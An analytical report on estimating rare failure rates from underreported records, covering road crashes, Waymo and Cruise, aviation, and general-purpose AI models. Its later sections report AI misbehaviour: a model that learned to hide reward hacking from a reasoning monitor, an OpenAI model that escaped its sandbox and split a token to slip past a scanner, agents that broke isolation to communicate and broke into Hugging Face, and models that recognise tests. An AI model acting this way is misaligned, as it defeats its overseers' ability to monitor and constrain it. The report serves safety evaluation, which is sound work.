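Part of the gap for damage-only crashes comes from how states define a reportable crash. The damage threshold was $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, so a crash that caused $1,000 in damage could be reportable in Arizona but not in the other two.

The definition mattered even more in a study that put cameras in the cars of 109 drivers around Washington, DC. The cameras recorded 82 crashes, of which 67 (82%) went unreported. But 49 of the crashes were slight bumps, such as hitting a kerb. If all of those went unreported, leaving them out lowers the unreported share to 55%.

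Because q rises with severity, using one value for every kind of crash would be a mistake. One in 198 crashes in police records is fatal, but the true figure is one in 422. An assessor who knew the true number of minor crashes and used the police ratio to predict fatal ones would predict more than twice as many as actually occur. Comparisons between human drivers and driverless cars have the same problem, because the operators of driverless cars may report even slight bumps.

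### When reporting becomes costly

If q, the probability that a failure is recorded, falls while the true failure rate stays the same, the record looks like reliability growth. For example, a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve the recorded rate. Such a fall is most likely when the operator would lose money or permission to operate because of a failure.

Operators with the most failures also have the strongest incentive to hide them. Suppose a good engine has 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and its airlines record 90% of them. A poor engine has 0.03, but its airlines are close to losing an approval and record only 40%, avoiding the rest by, for example, idling engines instead of shutting them down. The recorded rates are 0.009 and 0.012, so the poor engine's rate appears only a third higher when it is actually three times as high.

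An operator can also report an event but leave out a crucial detail. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters (2024)). Cruise filed the required crash report with NHTSA but did not disclose the dragging (Claims Journal (2024)).

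A crash database would have included this crash, with a human driver as its original cause. The record omitted the car's own failure, which was moving off with a person underneath. That omission would not change a count of crashes, but a count of dangerous decisions by the software would lack what was probably its most important entry. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

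Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA* that the agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise and required a plan for better compliance. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Such penalties should encourage honest reporting, but only if operators expect investigators to discover what they leave out.

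Training can have a similar effect on an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly. If the training score also depends on this reasoning, the model can learn to keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of such a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. For a monitor that relies on the written reasoning, q therefore fell from at most 0.89 to at most 0.64. If the model had taken the same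 number of shortcuts throughout, such a monitor would have shown a 28% fall in shortcuts.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the fall. Google could measure the change only because it could also find shortcuts by examining the solutions. Any shortcuts that both methods missed are absent from these percentages.

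### Estimating what two sources both missed

If two sources record failures separately, their overlap gives an estimate of how many failures neither recorded. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the FAA has reports of 40 defects and the manufacturer has reports of 60, with 30 defects on both lists. The FAA has half of the manufacturer's 60, so its q is probably about one half, and the total is about 80. In general,

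total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

The two lists contain 70 different defects between them, so about ten are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a defect more likely to be on the other. NHTSA's telephone survey shows what can happen when this is false, because it also asked about crashes that people had reported to nobody. Of the damage-only crashes, 64.2% were reported to the police, 78.8% to an insurer and 58.4% to both. Someone who had only the police and insurance lists would calculate a total of

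64.2 × 78.8 / 58.4 = 86.6

for every 100 crashes that happened. The lists contain 84.6 of these, so the formula implies that about two are missing from both, but the survey found 15.3. Drivers told the police about 74% of the crashes they reported to an insurer and only 27% of the others, probably because an expensive crash is worth reporting to both. Applying the formula separately to cheap and expensive crashes would remove some of the error.

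Capture-recapture also doesn't work if both lists of failures are empty, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero. In that case, an assessor has to estimate q from milder events and assume that the same value applies to serious ones. Judging by the road data, this would usually be cautious, since the police hear about a larger share of serious crashes. But an operator has more reason to conceal a serious failure, as the Cruise case shows.

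### Recorders, voluntary reports and audits

Automatic recording does not depend on anyone choosing to report a failure. The cameras in the Washington study captured 82 crashes, while drivers had reported only 15. But somebody still has to decide which events count, and a recorder cannot flag an event that its sensors miss. If a driverless car's crash log relied on the software that failed to detect the woman underneath, the log would omit the dragging too. A recorder therefore needs a way to detect failures that does not depend on the system it monitors.

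Another remedy is to protect people who report. The FAA lets airlines disclose violations without a civil penalty, but airlines were slow to use this protection. GAO found that only 96 of 3,031 eligible airlines had disclosed violations by September 1991, in a total of 292 reports. Many airlines doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs. *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight*, a 2014 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the FAA was still unaware of the root causes of the violations airlines disclosed. Without knowing the causes, an assessor cannot tell whether ten reports describe one recurring fault or ten different ones.

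Voluntary reports are better for finding hazards than for estimating rates. The airlines that volunteer may differ from the rest. A successful scheme also raises q, the probability that a failure is reported, so the recorded failure rate can double even when the true rate hasn't changed. A regulator that treated this rise as a decline in safety would discourage airlines from reporting.

Auditors can measure q, the fraction of failures that are recorded, by taking failures known from another source, such as repair invoices, and checking whether each one is in the record. When failures are rare, this is much more efficient than inspecting flights at random. A thousand ten-hour flights by twin-engine aircraft total 20,000 engine hours, in which engines with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would average 0.4 shutdowns. If auditors trace 30 known failures and find them all in the record,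 the 95% lower limit on q is 0.90. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after T hours with no recorded failures then rises only from 3.0/T to 3.3/T, although both limits are guaranteed to hold together only 90% of the time.

If there are too few real failures to trace, auditors can stage some, for example by feeding known wrong answers to the program that checks a reactor's test results. Thirty detections out of 30 would again support a q of at least 0.90, but only for failures like the ones the auditors thought to stage.

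## What do the miles driven by driverless cars show?

Police learn of almost all fatal road crashes, so underreporting matters least for the most important question about driverless cars, which is whether they are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving.

### The 2016 forecast

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

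A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, an assessor would need to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

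Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's regularly updated web page *Safety Impact*. The total three months earlier was 220.6 million (Waymo), so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed over two years to drive as far as Waymo's did in that quarter.

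"Driving to Safety" was still right that a company could not collect this evidence before releasing its cars. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its Phoenix taxi service to the public, it drove only 74,000 driverless miles there. At its recent pace, Waymo would need another 42 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

### Fatal crashes

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026. The first was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn, and another vehicle then struck the rider. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into an empty Waymo, according to a preliminary police account. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

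The first two crashes happened during the 271.3 million miles. They give a point estimate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with a 95% upper limit of 2.3. That limit is about twice the human figure of 1.09, but the human figure is for deaths, while Waymo's is for vehicles involved in fatal crashes. When two human drivers collide, both drivers' miles go into the human total but the crash is counted only once, so a fair comparison has to count it once for each vehicle.

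Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide the right kind of benchmark. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, where and when Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, just below Waymo's upper limit of 2.3. At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to have been involved in six fatal crashes instead of two, and the chance of two or fewer would be 6%.

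So the record does not quite show, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes. With the Dallas crash included, Waymo would need 352 million miles to show it. At its spring pace, it would have reached that total in late November 2026 if there was no fourth fatal crash.

An assessor could instead count only fatal crashes that a Waymo is known to have caused. With none in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit is 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, they also cause 1.1 per 100 million miles, so this comparison is just as close.

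### Less severe crashes

The evidence is much stronger for injuries. The counts in the first three rows below follow from the crash rates Waymo publishes and their percentage differences from human drivers' rates. The last row uses the IIHS benchmark.

| Severity | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 20% |
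| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |
| Death | 2 | 6.0 | 105% |

These limits treat the human rates as exact, which matters little statistically because they come from billions of miles.

The data were sufficient years ago to show that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles through October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only about three crashes, but its upper confidence limit of 1.1 per million miles was still well below the human rate.

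The three IIHS researchers checked the comparison independently. Companies must report even slight bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). They had 81% fewer nonfatal injury crashes per mile (68–89%). They had no fatal crashes, but only 1.1 would have been expected at the human rate.

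### Which human drivers, and on which streets?

Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The choice of streets for the benchmark can change the result more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27, or 1.9 with the same correction. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below IIHS's corrected one.

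The gap probably arises because IIHS uses the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's method seems better, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. The two benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles after the correction.

For deaths, the type of street could change the conclusion. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, compared with at least 20% of human drivers' crashes. If the human rate of fatal crashes on Waymo's mix of streets is half of IIHS's figure, Waymo would be expected to have had three fatal crashes, with a 43% chance of two or fewer.

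Waymo's cars are also often empty. About half of those in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often crashes caused an injury. But empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

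The average human driver is also an easy standard in some ways, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It is the right standard for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but not whether a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. The age of the human drivers' cars seems to matter less. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

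### New cities and unfamiliar conditions

Waymo's page lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because there had been none by the end of June 2026. In Atlanta, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so there was a 15% chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no safer. In October, a speeding car hit an SUV in Atlanta and then a stationary Waymo, and two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

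Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Los Angeles was much better evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten in the same 67 million miles. In July a car there struck a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo, and a woman was critically injured (ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026)). Even if the 67 million miles had included that crash, the upper limit on Waymo's serious crash rate would have been 0.07 per million miles, half the human rate.

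A small record can also make driverless cars look less safe than they are. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that rate was based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

None of these cities has much snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The record therefore provides very little evidence about safety in snow or on freeways. The risk in conditions that are rare within the record can be almost as uncertain. Suppose 2% of Waymo's miles were in heavy rain, and its cars had serious crashes in such rain at the ordinary human rate. They would have an average of 1.2 serious crashes in those 5.4 million miles, with a 31% chance of none.

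*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes estimating a separate accident rate for each driving condition and combining the rates according to how much each car drives in each condition. Popov found no real crash data detailed enough to test this on, so he made up an example with five cars and five conditions. Each car drives 100 miles without an accident. One car spends 45 of its miles in the most dangerous condition, which the assessor had expected to make up only 10% of driving.

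With Popov's priors, the expected accident rate for that car rises from 2.3 to 2.6 per 1,000 miles, even though the whole fleet has driven safely. The safe miles slightly lower the estimated rate in each condition, but they also show that this car drives in risky conditions more often than expected. Another car, which drives mostly in easy conditions, ends up at 1.9. (These rates are far higher than any real taxi's.) The fleet's average rate could therefore meet a safety target even if some cars' rates do not.

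Popov proposes sharing accident data across the fleet but calculating the risk separately for each car, so that a company could warn or stop only the cars at high risk. This depends on cars recognising the conditions they are in, and on the assessor dividing those conditions sensibly. If the assessor did not separate wet roads from dry ones, the method could not reveal a problem with wet roads.

### Software releases and recalls

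Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the car does not change, as Strigini points out in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that recent versions have driven most of them.

How much driving it takes to check a new release depends on the severity of the crashes. Over the 51 million miles that Waymo drove between April and June 2026, human drivers would have had about 191 injury crashes, 11 of them serious. A quarter is enough to check a release for injuries, and five or fewer serious crashes would show an improvement over human drivers at 95% confidence. A quarter is far too short to check for deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those three months, but the upper limit on its fatal crash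 rate is still 5.9 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

Waymo voluntarily recalled its entire fleet after a crash in Phoenix, according to Popov. The recall shows why an assessor cannot simply assume that each software release is at least as safe as the last. Millions of safe miles with earlier versions would not rule out a fault that a new release puts into every car at once.

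Mechanical faults are different because they can develop with age. One of Waymo's cars lost a front wheel in Austin, slightly injuring a passenger (Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*). As with aircraft engines, total miles are weak evidence about wear if most of those miles were driven while the cars were still new.

### Why disengagements are a poor measure

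Before companies remove the human driver, they test the car with a supervisor who can take over. Each take-over is called a disengagement. Disengagements per mile can fall without the car becoming safer, so a fall can be mistaken for reliability growth. This is because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Suppose a car has 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles, one of which prevented a crash. If engineers fix the causes of 90 harmless ones, such as hesitating at junctions, disengagements fall by 90% but the car is no safer without a supervisor.

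The rate also depends on the supervisor and the route. A company can lower it by testing on quieter roads or by telling supervisors to wait longer before they intervene. Even improving the software may not reduce crashes during testing. If the car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses one in 1,000 of these errors, there is one crash per million miles. If errors become ten times rarer but the supervisor grows bored and misses one in 100, the crash rate is the same.

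Kalra and Paddock describe a better use of the data, in which developers reconstruct what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. The number of crashes that intervening prevented per mile is much more relevant than the number of disengagements, but that number depends on how realistic the reconstruction is.

### Can minor crashes stand in for fatal ones?

There are so few deaths to count that Waymo's record allows only a rough test of whether fatal crashes have fallen as much as less severe ones. Injury crashes are 82% below the human rate. If fatal crashes had fallen by the same proportion, Waymo would have had 1.1 of them on average, with a 29% chance of at least two. Serious crashes are 95% below the human rate. If fatal crashes had fallen by that much, the average would be 0.3, with only a 4% chance of at least two.

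The count of two is therefore compatible with the reduction in all injury crashes, but hard to reconcile with the reduction in serious ones. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two crashes and an uncertain benchmark, but there is a plausible explanation. Waymo has avoided some kinds of crash much more successfully than others:

| Type of crash | Outcome counted | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate |
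|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | Injury | 15 | 404 |
| Single vehicle | Injury | 2 | 72 |
| Rear-end | Injury | 88 | 169 |
| Head-on | Airbag deployed | 9 | 13 |

The cars seem very good at avoiding crashes that they would cause, but they cannot always avoid crashes caused by others. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* attributes 34 of 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag mostly or entirely to others. The remaining crashes could be more or less deadly than the average human driver's crash, depending on how many are rear-end collisions in slow traffic, which seldom kill anyone, and how many involve a speeding driver crossing into the wrong lane, which are often fatal.

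Jang's results also suggest that the human ratio of minor to fatal crashes does not apply to driverless cars. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56% as large. A better prediction would apply Waymo's reduction for each type of crash to the number of people who die in crashes of that type. It still would not cover failures with no close human equivalent, such as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

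Simulation can help test whether the software avoids the kinds of crashes that human drivers have. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good reason to expect fewer deaths. But the sample contains only situations in which humans crashed, so it cannot show which situations humans handle easily and the software does not.

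### An operator with a much smaller record

Other companies have driven much less and publish few or no mileage figures. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were or may have been serious enough to report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its crash rate was two and a half times that of the human drivers in the study if it drove one million miles, but only a quarter of theirs if it drove ten million. Zoox would have to have driven at least 4.2 million miles to show at 95% confidence that it crashed less often than they did.

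None of the ten crashes is listed as driverless, so even with the mileage they would mainly describe the software and a human supervisor working together. For a driverless service that is just starting, the distances needed to beat the human rate with no crashes at all are:

| Severity | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 4.06 | 740,000 |
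| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million |

The first and last rates come from IIHS and the middle one from Waymo, whose streets may differ from a new operator's. At these rates, a small company could learn within months whether its cars crash unusually often, but it would need years to show anything about deaths. It could not use Waymo's record instead, because its own cars have different sensors and software.

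Jang's method does not need mileage, so it can include every operator, but it compares only the kinds of crash, not how often they happen. In rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the vehicle in front about as often as they are hit from behind. For driverless cars from companies other than Waymo, the ratio of hitting to being hit was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.45, so those cars, mostly Cruise's, also seem to have been good at not running into the vehicle ahead. But Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after a different kind of failure.

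## How much deployment evidence could justify trust in a general-purpose AI model?

A general-purpose AI model does many more kinds of task than a driverless car, from writing poems to answering chemistry questions, and its failures can be harder to detect. A car crash is usually obvious, but some of a model's worst failures would look like ordinary helpful answers. Exposure is plentiful, however, because people send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

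### Conversations, tasks and hours

The natural unit of exposure for a chatbot is a conversation. That unit works badly for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser and carry out many steps on their own. One conversation with an agent may involve a single search, while another involves a week of work. Counting tasks is better, but some failures occur only after a model has been working for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Ten thousand five-minute tasks would not expose a failure that takes an hour to occur.

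A failure is harder to define than a unit of exposure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of systemic risk from Californian and EU law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. Such harm would usually come long after the conversation that contributed to it, so a developer can look only for dangerous answers or actions, such as working instructions for a weapon. Most dangerous answers would never lead to a disaster, just as most engine shutdowns are not followed by a second shutdown.

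### A billion conversations without a catastrophe

Suppose a model has had a billion conversations, monitoring would notice one dangerous failure in ten, and it has noticed none. Correcting for missed failures, the 95% upper limit is

3.0 / (0.1 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation

At a billion conversations a day, that limit still allows 30 failures a day. Perfect monitoring would lower it to three a day. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, applied per conversation, would still allow one a day. To show that the model fails no more than once a year, it would have to run at this volume without a detected failure for three years if monitoring were perfect, or for 30 years if monitoring detected one failure in ten.

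The limit of 30 a day applies to dangerous answers that have not yet done visible harm. It does not make 30 disasters a day plausible, because disasters that each killed 50 people would be noticed, even if nobody traced the deaths to a conversation.

The calculation also counts every conversation as exposure, but a conversation about holiday plans gives the model no opportunity to help build a weapon. If one conversation in a million comes from somebody who wants that help, the billion conversations contain only 1,000 relevant demands, and the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% of those demands. If such people became ten times as common, dangerous answers would also become ten times as common, even though the model had not changed.

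### What the same record establishes about milder failures

If a model lies about having used a tool in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of a million conversations will contain about 100 cases, which is enough to estimate the rate to within 20%.

OpenAI uses such samples to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the reply, has the new model write another and counts the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, the company recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across all the models it studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the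 forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time when GPT-5.4's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5.

The forecasts could be wrong because users change what they ask or because the simulation is unrealistic. OpenAI found that the simulation caused much of the error, which is encouraging because engineers can improve it. But the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

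A monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and getting round restrictions, each affected less than 1% of runs, and the system found no sabotage or scheming. With ten million runs and perfect detection, the upper limit on the sabotage rate would be 3 in 10 million runs.

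However, IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many failures its monitoring misses in real use. The monitor caught everything employees had reported, which suggests it is good at finding failures a person would notice. Sabotage that a model tried to hide might be much harder to detect. If there is a 5% chance that the monitor cannot detect such sabotage at all, the record gives no 95% upper limit on the rate of sabotage.

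### Why the next billion conversations may be different

Developers replace models so quickly that each has little time to build a record. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. A model might serve a billion conversations a day for two months, with no detected failures, before its successor starts to take over. If monitoring detected only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the model's failure rate would still be one failure every two days.

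A model's successor may also be worse. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", using its browser as a calculator but presenting this as a search. In pre-release tests, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories of agent work.

All copies of a model share the same faults, so if somebody publishes a wording that defeats its safeguards, thousands of people can use it on the same day. An average of 30 failures a day could mean 11,000 on one day of the year and none on the rest. Agents can also affect one another, in which case their runs are not independent trials. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other in an OpenAI security test used an internal software service as a message board, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

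People who want to misuse a model choose their requests and can repeat them. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to defeat their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge classified the replies, and if it wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 safe replies as harmful, that alone could explain Olmo's 17.9%, but not Llama's 74%.

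If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a request harmfully, a test of 100 replies will almost always find no harmful answers. Somebody who makes the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the request, even without trying to defeat the safeguards, could change the one in 10,000 chance by several orders of magnitude.

Developers also keep giving models new abilities and more access. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The experiment's public instructions called for posting them to GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model broke out of its sandbox to post them there. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two to get it through. Earlier models had given up when they met obstacles like the sandbox,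 so their record was poor evidence of how this more persistent model would behave.

In the July security test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, describes Astra, the first model the company classified as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Conversations with models that lacked this ability do not count as exposure to the risk of its misuse.

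### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell tests from real use, it may behave better in tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about real use, so after n tests without a failure the upper limit is

3.0 / [(1 − r) × n]

If a model passes 100,000 tests without a failure and recognises none of them as tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability in deployment is about 3 in 100,000. If it recognises 99% of them, the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000, because only the other 1,000 tests can be assumed to show how it behaves in deployment. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit on that probability.

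OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. The model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulations that replayed real conversations. Its written reasoning also mentioned tests and oversight about equally often in real and simulated conversations. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to make tests much harder for the model to recognise.

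Even a billion ordinary conversations would not reveal that a model behaves badly only when a rare opportunity arises, such as access to an unmonitored payment system, because those conversations do not contain the opportunity. Software with an unknown maintenance mode poses a similar problem, except that a capable model might deliberately wait. AINews reports that scheming appeared in artificial tests but not in real use. That could mean that the tests are unrealistic, or that real use has not yet offered the same opportunities.

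### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

A count of harmful replies uses only part of the available evidence. It treats two queries the same if both received safe replies, even if one had a 1% chance of a harmful reply and the other a one in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and uses the largest values in a small sample of queries to forecast the largest in a much bigger sample.

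They first convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The highest score among n queries should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of queries exceed, so

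ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

and the corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On this line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore a 1.7% chance of a harmful reply.

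Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100–1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000–90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

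Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. Its predictions of whether the worst query would be more likely than not to produce a harmful answer were correct 75% of the time.

The experiments extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues think this would require only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. The formula's forecast also approaches 100% as the number of queries grows, so it cannot describe a behaviour that no query could produce. Finally, Jones and colleagues assumed in their experiments that test queries and real ones come from the same source, which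 excludes misusers who adapt to the model.

Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to estimate how often very small models would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). They searched for inputs that made the token more likely and weighted each one to correct for its rarity. They also tried splitting the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 inputs gave 100 million combinations. Importance sampling had the smaller average error.

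Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, so it gives an estimate of zero. Recombination treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate. They propose moving towards the failure in steps. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance given the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of 10⁻⁹, and an assessor can measure each step with a modest sample. In two of three small models, their method was clearly more accurate than recombination when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

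Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from larger models. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its replies and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in a million times and the altered model once in 100. A thousand samples from the altered model will contain about ten harmful replies, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000, so the estimate is

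10 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶

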